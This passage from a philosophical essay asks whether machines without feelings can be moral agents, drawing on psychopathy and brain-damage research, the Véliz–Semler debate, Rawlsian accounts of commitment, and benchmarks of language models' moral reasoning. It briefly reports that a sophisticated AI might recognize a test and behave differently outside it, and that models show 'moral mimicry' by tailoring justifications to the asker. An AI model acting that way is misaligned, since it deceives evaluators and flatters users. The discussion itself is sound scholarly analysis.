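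Larsen argued in 2020 that psychopathy researchers had wrongly assumed that psychopaths have no emotions. They therefore predicted that psychopaths would be completely unable to make moral judgments, but found small differences at most. Larsen thinks psychopaths feel some emotions, such as fear, less strongly than other people do, so we should expect their moral judgments to be slightly unusual. This fits the small correlations well. But it also means that nobody has shown that moral knowledge can survive the loss of moral feeling, because nobody in these studies had completely lost it.

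### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, may remain intelligent but show little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six such patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients answered normally when the harm was impersonal, and they rejected harming people for selfish reasons. But they were more willing than the others to harm someone with their own hands to save several people, for instance by smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find the people hiding with it.

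Other studies of such patients have had similar results, according to a review of research on brain damage, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. The patients decide faster in these extreme cases and show less of the slight sweating that goes with emotional arousal. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite effect in people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. They were more aroused by the dilemmas than healthy people were, and less willing to harm one person to save others. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports greater willingness to do so among people without brain damage who have difficulty identifying their own feelings.

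These findings support a link between emotion and the refusal to harm someone directly, but they do not show that people with weaker emotions understand morality less well. The patients gave the same answer as the utilitarian program at the checkpoint, and philosophers still argue about whether that answer is right.

The patients do not have less of every emotion, either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A calculating player would accept any offer, since a little is better than nothing. Patients with this damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently because they got angrier. *The role of social cognition in decision making* treats this result as contradicting the patients' answers to the moral dilemmas if the explanation is just a loss of emotion, and points out that the game involved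 real money while the dilemmas had no consequences. Cima and colleagues also doubted that a lack of guilt or embarrassment could explain why the patients differed only on one narrow class of dilemmas. They suggested that emotion might work like a volume control, affecting how wrong an act seems while something else in the mind decides that it is wrong.

The patients also tend to judge an action by its outcome more than by the intention behind it, so they are too lenient about failed attempts to do harm. If a soldier fires at a farmer out of spite and misses, most people will think he did something terrible, but a patient with this damage may think it hardly matters because nobody got hurt. This is a more serious failure of moral understanding than a willingness to sacrifice one person for five, although it may come more from difficulty in imagining other minds than from a lack of sympathy.

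The age at which the damage occurs matters a great deal. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage early in life can interfere with moral development and lead to severe antisocial behavior that repeated attempts at correction fail to change. People injured as adults have already spent decades feeling guilty, sorry and ashamed, and they may keep what they learned from those feelings after the feelings have faded. The evidence from adult patients is therefore compatible with the view that people need moral feeling to learn right from wrong.

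### Kennett's argument from autism

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (Kennett, 2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral, though that was the usual explanation. According to the psychology of the time, autistic people lacked empathy too, and more obviously. Yet Kennett wrote that some of them become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in the blog post *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010).

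Kennett thought the real difference was that autistic people care whether they have good reasons for what they do, and psychopaths don't. For example, an autistic man may not sense when a crying friend wants company and when she wants to be alone. So he asks her, works out a rule and follows it carefully because he thinks he ought to treat her well. Kennett concluded that autistic people's moral thinking supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's.

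If she is right, this is the best human precedent for a moral machine without sympathy. Such a machine would also have to work out from explicit reasons what others know by feeling.

Kennett's critics replied that she had failed to distinguish between two meanings of "empathy", understanding what others think or feel and caring about them. Autistic people may find the first difficult but still care. A woman who fails to notice that her friend is upset may be very sorry as soon as he tells her. The philosopher Michael Slote made a similar argument against Kennett. Later research generally supports him, and suggests that autistic people's difficulty with empathy lies mostly in understanding other people's minds, not in concern for them. If Kennett's conscientious autistic people do care about others, they are not examples of morality without sympathy.

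Autistic people's difficulty with understanding others may be less one-sided than philosophers have supposed. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) criticizes arguments that autistic people lack moral agency because they lack empathy, and argues that the evidence for this lack of empathy is shaky. The philosopher Deborah Barnbaum went furthest and placed autistic people outside the moral community altogether, while Nathan Stout claimed only that they struggle with the finer points of moral judgment. Non-autistic people often misread autistic people too, yet nobody concludes that non-autistic people are not moral agents. There is good reason to reject Barnbaum's conclusion, because it would exclude many people from moral life on the basis of a disputed psychological theory, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

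A follower of Hume can also accept Kennett's description of her cases and deny that they support Kant. The man who carefully follows his rule about the crying friend wants to do right by her, and that desire could be one of Hume's calm passions. Kennett could reply that he has the desire only because he first sees a reason to help. The disagreement then depends on whether reason can move anyone by itself, an old dispute that observing autistic people cannot settle.

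Part of Kennett's argument holds despite these objections. Someone who does not instinctively know what others feel can find out by asking and reasoning, and can become a good friend that way. That should encourage engineers who want a robot to recognize distress without feeling any. But the autistic man asks because his friend matters to him, and the argument doesn't show how a machine could come to care about someone through reasoning alone.

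### From people to machines

People with unusually weak moral feelings can evidently still give mostly ordinary answers to moral questions. So a machine's good answers are poor evidence that it has moral feelings, and a machine without them won't necessarily give bad answers. This is encouraging for Wallach and Allen's more modest aim of getting machines to behave acceptably.

We can't conclude much more from this evidence, because every person in these studies had feelings. Even the most callous prisoner has been hurt and frightened, and probably lonely, so he knows from experience what he is threatening people with. A machine that feels nothing lacks this knowledge as well as sympathy. Managing with little of something also doesn't prove that one can manage without it. Sailors could stay healthy on a small amount of vitamin C, but those who got none developed scurvy.

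They also grew up among other people. Someone scolded the future psychopath for hitting his sister and may have comforted him when she hit back. He learned the word "wrong" when people around him were angry, hurt or ashamed, and he could see that it mattered to them even if it did not matter much to him. Engineers can give a machine descriptions of many such scenes, but the machine does not take part in them the way a child does when he wants his mother to stop being angry.

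Comparing machines with psychopaths can also make machines look worse than they are. Psychopaths do harm because they want money, sex, status or excitement and guilt does not hold them back. A checkpoint gun wants none of these things and cannot get bored. So we can't use psychopaths' crimes to predict how a machine without guilt would behave, or their correct answers to questionnaires to judge what it would understand. For that we would need to study an adult who had never felt anything or lived with anyone, and no such person has ever existed.

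## Can an agent that feels nothing act for moral reasons?

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) asked whether a zombie, an imaginary being built exactly like a human but without experiences, could be a moral agent. Moral zombies would give to charity, protect vulnerable people and betray their friends just as people do, but they would not enjoy saving a life or feel guilty about taking one.

Véliz thought we can imagine moral zombies doing good and harm, but then a hurricane does harm too. She denied that we can make sense of them as moral agents. She compared them with algorithms, which in her view also feel nothing and which already make some decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire. Her case combines two arguments. One is about understanding:

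1. A moral agent must understand what it does to others when it hurts them.
2. Nobody can understand this without having felt pleasure and pain.
3. Therefore a being that has never felt anything is not a moral agent.

The other is about valuing:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that feels can value anything.
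4. Therefore a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent.

Semler, who wrote her doctoral thesis at Oxford under Véliz's supervision, rejects both arguments. She and Véliz both use "moral agent" to mean a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler imagines engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent and can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have the four abilities a moral agent needs: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them.

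### Acting and wanting

On the standard theory of action, people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Beliefs need not feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, though no particular feeling accompanies that belief.

Desires are harder for Semler, because wanting often feels like something. Her example is a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard. The teacher may feel nothing in particular about the marker, or even about her further aim of sharing what she knows. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the wanting. This reply is too quick, because a defender of the pleasure theory could say that to want something is to be disposed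 to enjoy the prospect of it, and that disposition exists before we get the thing.

Her examples show that a particular desire need not feel like anything. It is less clear that a being that had never felt anything could have desires. A check has value without being money, but only if there is money in the account behind it. Similarly, the teacher's wish for a marker may matter to her only because she has feelings about other things.

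But Véliz's own thought experiment helps Semler. A moral zombie gives to charity, so something other than a feeling must move it to give. If we can imagine zombies at all, we can imagine purposeful behavior without feeling. Véliz calls her position Humean and appeals to Hume's claim that beliefs alone do not move people to act morally. But the zombie is moved by something besides beliefs, so her argument also requires the claim that whatever moves it is not a moral motive.

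### Rodogno and the concept of wrongness

Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in new combinations. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. She grants that a being without consciousness would lack one part of the concept of pain, which is what pain feels like. But such a being could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing pain is bad. People use the same kind of knowledge when they think about somebody else's toothache.

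The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks this leaves out too much. According to Semler, Rodogno holds that a person can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if she has a firm grasp of when certain emotions are called for. He compares moral wrongness to the color red. A blind woman with a device that told her the light frequency of everything she touched could draw most of the conclusions about colors that sighted people draw. But Rodogno argues that she could not understand why some colors calm people or make them happy, because those effects depend on how the colors look.

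Semler finds it implausible that the blind woman has no concept of red just because she misses a few connections. She can also learn that blue calms people, and she might work out that red suggests anger, since people associate it with fire and blood. Rodogno also holds that people need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness as they grow up. Semler accepts that humans usually learn it this way, but thinks another kind of agent could learn it from examples or definitions.

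She seems right about the ordinary use of the word "wrong". The blind woman learns about colors and moods from people who can see, and a machine would learn when guilt is appropriate from people who feel guilty, but knowledge learned from others can be perfectly good.

Semler also appeals to zombies, which use moral words just as we do because they are built just as we are. Zombies may show that an agent can do without the feeling of guilt, but they don't show that it can do without any state that affects behavior as guilt does. A zombie has such a state. After an accident it lies awake, avoids the widow and drives more slowly for months, though it feels nothing. The checkpoint gun has no state that produces effects like these.

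### Responding to reasons

Semler divides the third ability, responsiveness to moral reasons, into three parts. A machine at the checkpoint would first have to notice what matters morally, for example that the long object is a crutch. It would then have to count this as a reason against firing. Finally, it would have to hold its fire for that reason, and be ready to act differently if the object turned out to be a rifle. A person, too, may have the second ability but be weak in the first, knowing that causing pain is wrong but being poor at reading pain in faces.

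Véliz denies that machines act for moral reasons in the sense that matters. A robot might offer to carry a woman's shopping, but in Véliz's view the woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has only an instruction to help. Nobody can persuade an algorithm, she wrote, only program it, and a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after thinking about what its killing does. In 2021 this was a fair description of a program that sorted job applications. Language models now change what they do when someone gives them a reason in plain words, so to keep her view Véliz would have to say that giving them a reason is still a kind of programming.

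Her case of the trodden foot is a better test. A woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. We could learn more by varying the case. If the zombie stays put when it can tell that she is joking, or when stepping back would crush a child, it is tracking pain and harm, not just the word "stop". That would be good evidence that her pain is a reason the zombie acts on, though it might still not mind that she is hurt.

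Véliz thinks the minding is essential, because an agent must be able to "feel the pull" of a reason. Semler replies that people often feel this pull, but that this does not make it necessary. If we discovered that a woman had made a long series of sensible and flexible moral decisions without any feeling influencing them, we would be surprised, but we would hardly conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons all along. Feelings can also pull people the wrong way, and people then have to reason against those feelings.

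### Does understanding harm require having been hurt?

A clerk might apply a moral rulebook perfectly without seeing the point of any of its rules. Semler describes what the clerk lacks using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why it was wrong to shoot the farmer can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude that shooting him was wrong from the fact that he was harmless and could not hear the order. If told only that it was wrong, she can find the reason. She can also do this in similar cases, such as when a deaf driver fails to stop at the barrier. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

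Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain. People imagine what an action would do to others, remember what being hurt is like and flinch. She does not think they must have suffered every kind of pain to understand it, since someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labor and want to help her.

Semler doubts that our own feelings help as much as this suggests. Someone who has sometimes been sad should not assume that she therefore understands depression. A man can grasp why it matters how his female colleagues are treated without having been a woman at work, and we excuse him too easily if we say he can't. People know that it is wrong to torment an octopus even though nobody can imagine being one. Semler also cites the philosopher Dror, who argued in a paper on oppression that the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than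 exactly what the hurt feels like.

Semler admits that everyone in these examples has felt something, and that her claim is partly speculative because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She therefore asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt one pain should help anyone understand so many others.

Véliz could easily answer the second question. Anyone who has burned a hand has learned that a state can be bad for whoever is in it, regardless of what other people think. An octopus's pain may feel very different from ours, but we suppose it is bad for the octopus in the same way. A machine that has felt nothing knows that people call pain bad and try to avoid it, much as it knows that chess players try not to lose their queen.

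The first question is harder for Véliz. To decide what to do, a machine may only need to know that a burn is worse than a pinch and that both count against an action. A *full* understanding of harm plausibly requires having been hurt, but Véliz has to show that even the minimum understanding needed for responsibility requires it. If Levy is right about psychopaths, there is a middle position in which less understanding might reduce blame without removing it.

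Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, question whether a small amount of feeling could make such a large moral difference. Suppose a machine has every ability that a person needs except sentience, and an upgrade then makes it as sentient as a shrimp but changes nothing else. If sentience was all it lacked, the machine would go at once from having the moral standing of a chair to being a full member of society. They find this wildly disproportionate. A small addition can sometimes have a large effect, as when the last digit of a combination opens a safe, but the example still challenges the view that a bare minimum of sentience is enough.

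Véliz says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. An agent may also need to meet some threshold of sensitivity to pain and have moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. She makes these points to explain how psychopaths can be sentient without being full moral agents. But she thought psychopaths lacked moral emotions, and the evidence for that is much weaker than it looked in 2021.

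### Can a machine care?

Véliz argues that an AI that feels nothing can have values only as items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs. She quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks that without emotion all options would be "on an equal footing". But a machine's options would not be on an equal footing if its makers gave a farmer's life a weight of ten and a quick decision a weight of one. The objection has to be that nothing on the list matters to the machine.

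Semler treats this as a problem about motivation. People often do the right thing because it feels good or because they would feel guilty otherwise, but most philosophers accept that we sometimes help others simply for their sake or because it is right. Semler argues that if moral motives need not aim at feelings, moral motivation could exist without feelings.

The argument refutes the view that people help others in order to feel good, but Véliz does not need to hold that view. Véliz claims that caring is itself something felt. A father who runs into the road after his child feels something, even though he is not doing it to get a pleasant feeling. Semler's better reply is that a robot could still want others to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

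Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and say that a machine can value people without having warm feelings toward them, if it reliably gives weight to how their lives go when it deliberates and acts, and does so for their sake. They also describe an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care whether she is happy. Her case shows that people can value things other than feelings. But she may be thrilled when a painting goes well and miserable when it doesn't, so her case leaves open whether a being without feelings could value anything.

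They also discuss the objection that such a machine would feel nothing about anything, so nothing could be good for it. They think that if an agent can state and revise its own goals, it is paternalistic to tell it that those goals are not good for it. But paternalism is objectionable because it overrides someone's view of their own life, and whether the machine has such a view is still disputed.

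Part of this disagreement is about what "caring" means. A machine without feelings can care if caring means reliably giving weight to someone's interests, but not if it means being glad or sorry about what happens to them. The soldier at the checkpoint who thinks the stranger may be lost cares in both senses. The remaining question is in which sense a person must care before we can hold her responsible.

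Semler considers the objection that her robot is not a true moral agent because only conscious intentional actions really count. She replies that a critic would have to explain what is special about such actions, and might end up disqualifying much of what people do without thinking, such as braking when a ball rolls into the road. But the critic can avoid this by requiring only that the *agent* be conscious, not that every action be conscious. Semler herself separates the capacity for moral agency from its exercise in a particular case.

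She concedes that she is unlikely to persuade philosophers who, like Strawson, put emotions at the center of responsibility. She suggests that they might welcome her argument as a reason to prefer their kind of theory. So even if all four of her arguments succeed and a robot could act for moral reasons, she has not shown that it would be appropriate to resent one.

### Keshet on sampling and commitment

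The computer scientist Joseph Keshet objects to language models on different grounds. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), he argues that responsibility requires commitment. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend expresses a commitment to a course of action, however bad, and we can ask him to answer for it. Someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure expresses no such commitment. According to Keshet, commitment in turn requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. A thermometer doesn't meet the first requirement, since its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it. If it reads wrongly, it is broken, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken.

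Keshet thinks language models have neither. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same question can therefore get different answers. Suppose the checkpoint machine ran on a model that gave "wait" a probability of 70 percent and "fire" 30 percent. It might spare a farmer on Monday and shoot his brother on Tuesday in the same circumstances. Keshet is surely right that this variation is not free choice.

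Keshet's argument depends on the claim that the model's words mean nothing to it and that it does not own what it does, rather than on randomness. Keshet mentions that engineers can remove the randomness by making a model always pick the likeliest token, but would still not consider the machine a moral agent.

Keshet supports this claim by explaining that the models learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing, so they pick up patterns in how words are used but not, he thinks, what the words mean. This description is incomplete, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. More importantly, describing a system in statistical terms does not show that it doesn't act for reasons. A physiologist could describe a soldier's decision to hold her fire entirely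 in terms of charged particles crossing cell membranes, but her reason would still be that the stranger might be lost.

In Keshet's most useful example, a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, and it can neither reconcile the two nor treat either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but when a friend reminds them of what they said last week, they usually feel some need to explain themselves. If models behave as Keshet says, that counts against their having commitments. But a better model might not behave this way, and Keshet would then have to rely on the claim that it still does not own its principles.

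Keshet does not say that a moral agent must be able to feel pain or guilt. A machine would pass his test if it had commitments of its own and a first-person point of view, both of which he finds missing in present models. He and Véliz agree that existing models are not moral agents, but Véliz would reject even a machine that passed his test if it felt nothing, while Keshet might accept it.

### Is commitment something we can test?

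Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think we can define commitment without looking for an owner behind the behavior. They start from *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which the political philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with deeply different beliefs could live together on fair terms. Rawls counted someone as a full member of society if she had two abilities, which he called moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to act because of them, not merely in line with them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine with no feelings could in principle have both, though they believe no current system does.

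Acting from a principle is the difficult part, as it was for Kant. One proposal is to look at the role this requirement plays in Rawls's theory. Rawls wanted to rule out citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and would break them once they became powerful enough. Such citizens' obedience is fragile. On this view, an agent acts from a principle if it would still follow the principle when breaking it would benefit the agent. Kant's shopkeeper fails this test if he would overcharge a child whenever he was sure that nobody would find out.

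This test is easier to apply to machines than to people. Researchers can put copies of the same system through thousands of simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and check whether they apply the same principles each time. They can also look inside the system for signs that the principle is causing the decision. Nobody can do this with a citizen, and Kant thought that people cannot be certain even of their own motives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar caution that a sophisticated system may recognize a test and behave differently outside it.

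The proposal explains well what is wrong with the shopkeeper, but reliability can have causes other than commitment. One mechanism it lists for keeping a machine faithful to its principles is a monitor that blocks any action that would break them. A man in handcuffs can be relied on not to pick pockets, but we don't credit him with honesty. Looking inside the machine might show whether the principle shapes what it sets out to do or only stops it at the last moment, but if that difference matters, commitment involves more than reliability.

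The test also works only on agents that can be tempted. An agent gains from breaking a rule only if the rule keeps it from something it wants. The citizens and machines Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have in mind possess both moral powers, so they have aims of their own that justice may frustrate. A checkpoint gun has no such aims. It would hold its fire in every trial where it was instructed to, but this would not show any commitment.

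### What Rawls said about guilt

Rawls had already connected the sense of justice closely with guilt in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his account, children who love and trust their parents feel guilty when they disobey them. Later they feel guilty about letting down friends and partners, and eventually about breaking principles of justice even when the victims are strangers. Rawls thought that someone who never felt guilty about treating his friends unfairly would show that he had no real ties to them.

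Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set aside Rawls's earlier book and expect that at least some of their arguments would fail on its account. The reason they give, which does not concern guilt, is that their case often depends on Rawls's attempt in *Political Liberalism* to describe citizens without relying on any disputed theory of human nature or the mind.

According to the earlier book, a citizen's sense of justice survives temptation because she would feel guilty if she cheated people with whom she has ties of trust. Without guilt, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar need something else to keep a machine's commitment firm, and they suggest training, written principles and monitoring. These may work, but Véliz and Semler disagree about whether they produce the same commitment by other means or only similar behavior.

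The later book also addresses a narrower question. Its definition of a citizen leaves out disputed views of the mind because reasonable people disagree about them, which is no evidence that those views are false. Similarly, a court can treat witnesses of every religion alike without deciding that religion is irrelevant to how people ought to live. Véliz could therefore accept Rawls's account of citizenship and still believe that moral agency requires feeling.

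Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer the skeptics without relying on Rawls. They call the extra ingredient that skeptics demand "champagne understanding", by analogy with the distinction between champagne and other sparkling wine. They argue that it makes no practical difference to cooperation if machines do their share of the work, keep to fair terms and can justify their proposals to others. This is persuasive about cooperation, but people want more than that from someone who has killed a member of their family, and they may reasonably care whether he is sorry.

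### How much of the dispute is about the word "agent"?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders take the least demanding view of moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They discuss a "mind-less morality" without first settling whether machines have minds, feelings or free will. For them, an agent is anything that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something qualifies depends on which of its features we choose to observe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any of them violates it. On this view, animals and organizations can be moral agents too.

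Suppose the threshold at the checkpoint is that nobody unarmed dies. On Floridi and Sanders's account, a gun that reacts to movement, switches itself to night mode and adjusts its own settings after mistakes would be a moral agent, and it would become evil the first time it killed an unarmed farmer. If the army locked the settings to make the gun more predictable, the gun would stop being a moral agent, at least for anyone who can see the settings. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a similar point against Floridi and Sanders. It notes that a program's designer can tell whether the program can modify the table that controls it, even if a user can't. It argues that a program that can't modify its table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

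Véliz disagrees with Floridi and Sanders less than she suggests by presenting them as her opposites. They separate being a source of good or evil, which they call accountability, from being responsible, which in their view requires the right mental states. Véliz agrees that a moral zombie can do good and evil. They differ here mainly over the term "moral agent", which Véliz refuses to apply to a moral zombie because she thinks it implies that we may praise or blame it.

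Véliz fears that if people call algorithms moral agents, the companies that design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful with the term, but machines could still be moral agents even if calling them that helped companies avoid blame.

Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), offers more exact terms. A deontic moral agent is one whose actions can be morally wrong, and a responsible moral agent is one that people can also hold responsible. Under this distinction, a machine could do wrong without being to blame. Floridi and Sanders could accept that, although Semler sets stricter requirements than they do even for a deontic agent.

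Véliz and Semler mean much the same by "moral agent" but disagree about what it takes to be one. They disagree about whether a being that has never been hurt can understand harm well enough to be responsible for causing it, and whether it can want someone to be safe in a way that amounts to a moral motive. Semler makes the stronger case that such a being could recognize moral reasons and act on them, though Véliz is more convincing that nothing would matter to it. Experiments can't settle the dispute, because a machine that met Semler's conditions for moral agency would behave just as Véliz says a zombie would.

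They disagree less about existing machines. In her thesis, Semler argued that the AI systems of the time had no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so could not act intentionally, let alone for moral reasons. She concluded that it is wrong to hand them moral decisions even if their answers are reliable, because what should be a moral action then becomes mere behavior. She also thinks that a future machine could be a responsible moral agent but unsuited to some roles because it is not conscious.

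## How far have trained AI systems learned right from wrong?

A language model acquires its moral judgments in roughly three stages. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people praising, blaming and forgiving each other. Its developers then reward the answers that people rate highly. Finally, some companies give the model written principles to learn from. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which gives reasons as well as rules, to train its model Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec also gives both, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

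Wallach and Allen expected a hybrid machine to have a trained part and a separate part that checked the results against principles. In language models, the principles mostly serve as more training material, so researchers have to test Claude to find out what it will do and can't rely on reading its constitution. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has specialized models that don't fully fit it. A system for guarding a checkpoint would presumably be specialized too. Most of the research tests general-purpose models on written questions, so it shows more about what a machine can learn than about how a weapon would behave.

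### Do models give good moral advice?

Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, according to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same research as showing that people may prefer a model's advice to a professional's.

These findings are about people's impressions. Developers train models on people's ratings, so it is unsurprising that people like the answers, and patient, well-organized prose can make ordinary advice seem wise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related illusion called "linguistic pareidolia". People perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds, even when the text is poor evidence of one. Advice can be good even if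 the model giving it doesn't understand it, but people liking the advice is only weak evidence that it is good.

*MoReBench* (2025) is a more demanding test that scores a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas. One criterion might be whether the answer lists the people affected, and some criteria count for more than others. Another AI system judges whether the model's answer meets each criterion. If the checkpoint were one of the dilemmas, a criterion might be whether the answer mentions that the stranger may be deaf. Leading models earned only about 60 to 75 percent of the available credit.

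Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had tried to list everything relevant, while the models had written ordinary answers. A sensible adviser leaves some things out. So they gave the models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89 percent of what was in the philosophers' rubrics, compared with 71 percent for its ordinary answers. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68 to 88 percent. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote the criteria to comply, the models' original answers gained 18 points on average.

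This is good evidence that models can identify what philosophers think an answer should consider, but weaker evidence of how well they weigh those considerations. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, wrote rubrics that covered 81 percent of the philosophers' content, though its ordinary answers scored only 54 percent. If a small model can list considerations almost as well as the best models, listing them is probably the easy part. Zhu and Lazar agree that turning the list into a reasonable answer is a different task.

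Zhu and Lazar also counted considerations that appeared on only one side, and found more than twice as many in the models' rubrics as in the philosophers'. Listing more considerations doesn't necessarily show better moral judgment. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which considerations were unique, and its own rubrics had by far the highest ratio, 4.4 to 1. They required a separate comparison of the wording to agree with GPT-5.4, which reduces the risk of bias toward its own rubrics but may not remove it.

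Lazar had earlier co-written more skeptical work. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warned in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests of moral competence mostly check whether models match human judgments. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues objected in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) that the usual scenarios point out the morally relevant features in advance, and that few tests check whether a model can recognize when it needs more information. They therefore scored five abilities: identifying relevant features, weighing them, connecting them with reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and noticing missing information. Zhu and Lazar cite the study on both sides of the debate. Under favorable conditions, judges rated the models' reasoning at a human level or better, but morally irrelevant factors could shift that reasoning.

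At the checkpoint, the most important skill may be noticing what information is missing. A model given a written dilemma reads that the stranger is deaf, but a sentry has to think of that possibility herself and flash a light to find out. According to Zhu and Lazar, a 2025 test called EgoNormia used first-person video to examine whether models understood the norms of physical and social situations. The best models of the time did far worse than people. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but doing well on written dilemmas doesn't show that they have.

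### Do their verdicts survive rewording?

A model's judgment that it is wrong to read a colleague's private messages should not change because the person asking has just lost a cat. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes another weakness, "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Training on people's ratings could easily encourage this, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

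*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its researchers made morally irrelevant changes to cases and asked eight models to pick out the morally relevant features. The changes significantly affected how many features each model listed, but the content of the lists was much the same. For example, a model might list "deaf and frightened" as one feature in one version of a case and as two in another.

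Both results could be right, because a model could identify the farmer, the spade and the unanswered order every time and still weigh them differently when the wording changed. A stable list of features is useful to someone who wants advice, since she can weigh them herself. An autonomous gun has to either fire or wait, so it also needs to weigh them consistently.

Irrelevant things such as a bad night's sleep influence soldiers too, so the 30 percent figure would be more informative alongside a figure for people given the same cases. But soldiers don't all sleep badly on the same night, whereas if an army used copies of one model at every checkpoint, the same irrelevant detail could mislead all of them.

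### Can they tell a moral wrong from a broken rule?

The questions Blair asked prisoners would be a poor test for a language model, because psychologists have written about the moral/conventional distinction for decades. A model that gave the right answers might only be repeating what they wrote.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a way to look inside models. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple program that learns which direction in the space of activations corresponds to a particular concept. The researchers trained six probes, one for each category in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

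The six directions were related but distinct, so the models have more than a general detector for badness. The directions' average similarity was 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was lower for a comparable set of nonmoral concepts. When two kinds of concern conflicted in a dilemma, its direction partly combined the directions of the two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The models therefore represent more than a simple sum of good and bad points.

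Moral foundations theory makes a division similar to the moral/conventional distinction. It separates care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Hitting a classmate would belong with the first three, and talking back to a teacher with authority. The researchers found no evidence of this division in the models, but their test was too weak to find any. There are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten. Models represent different kinds of wrong differently, but this doesn't establish whether they represent hitting as wrong regardless of the rules.

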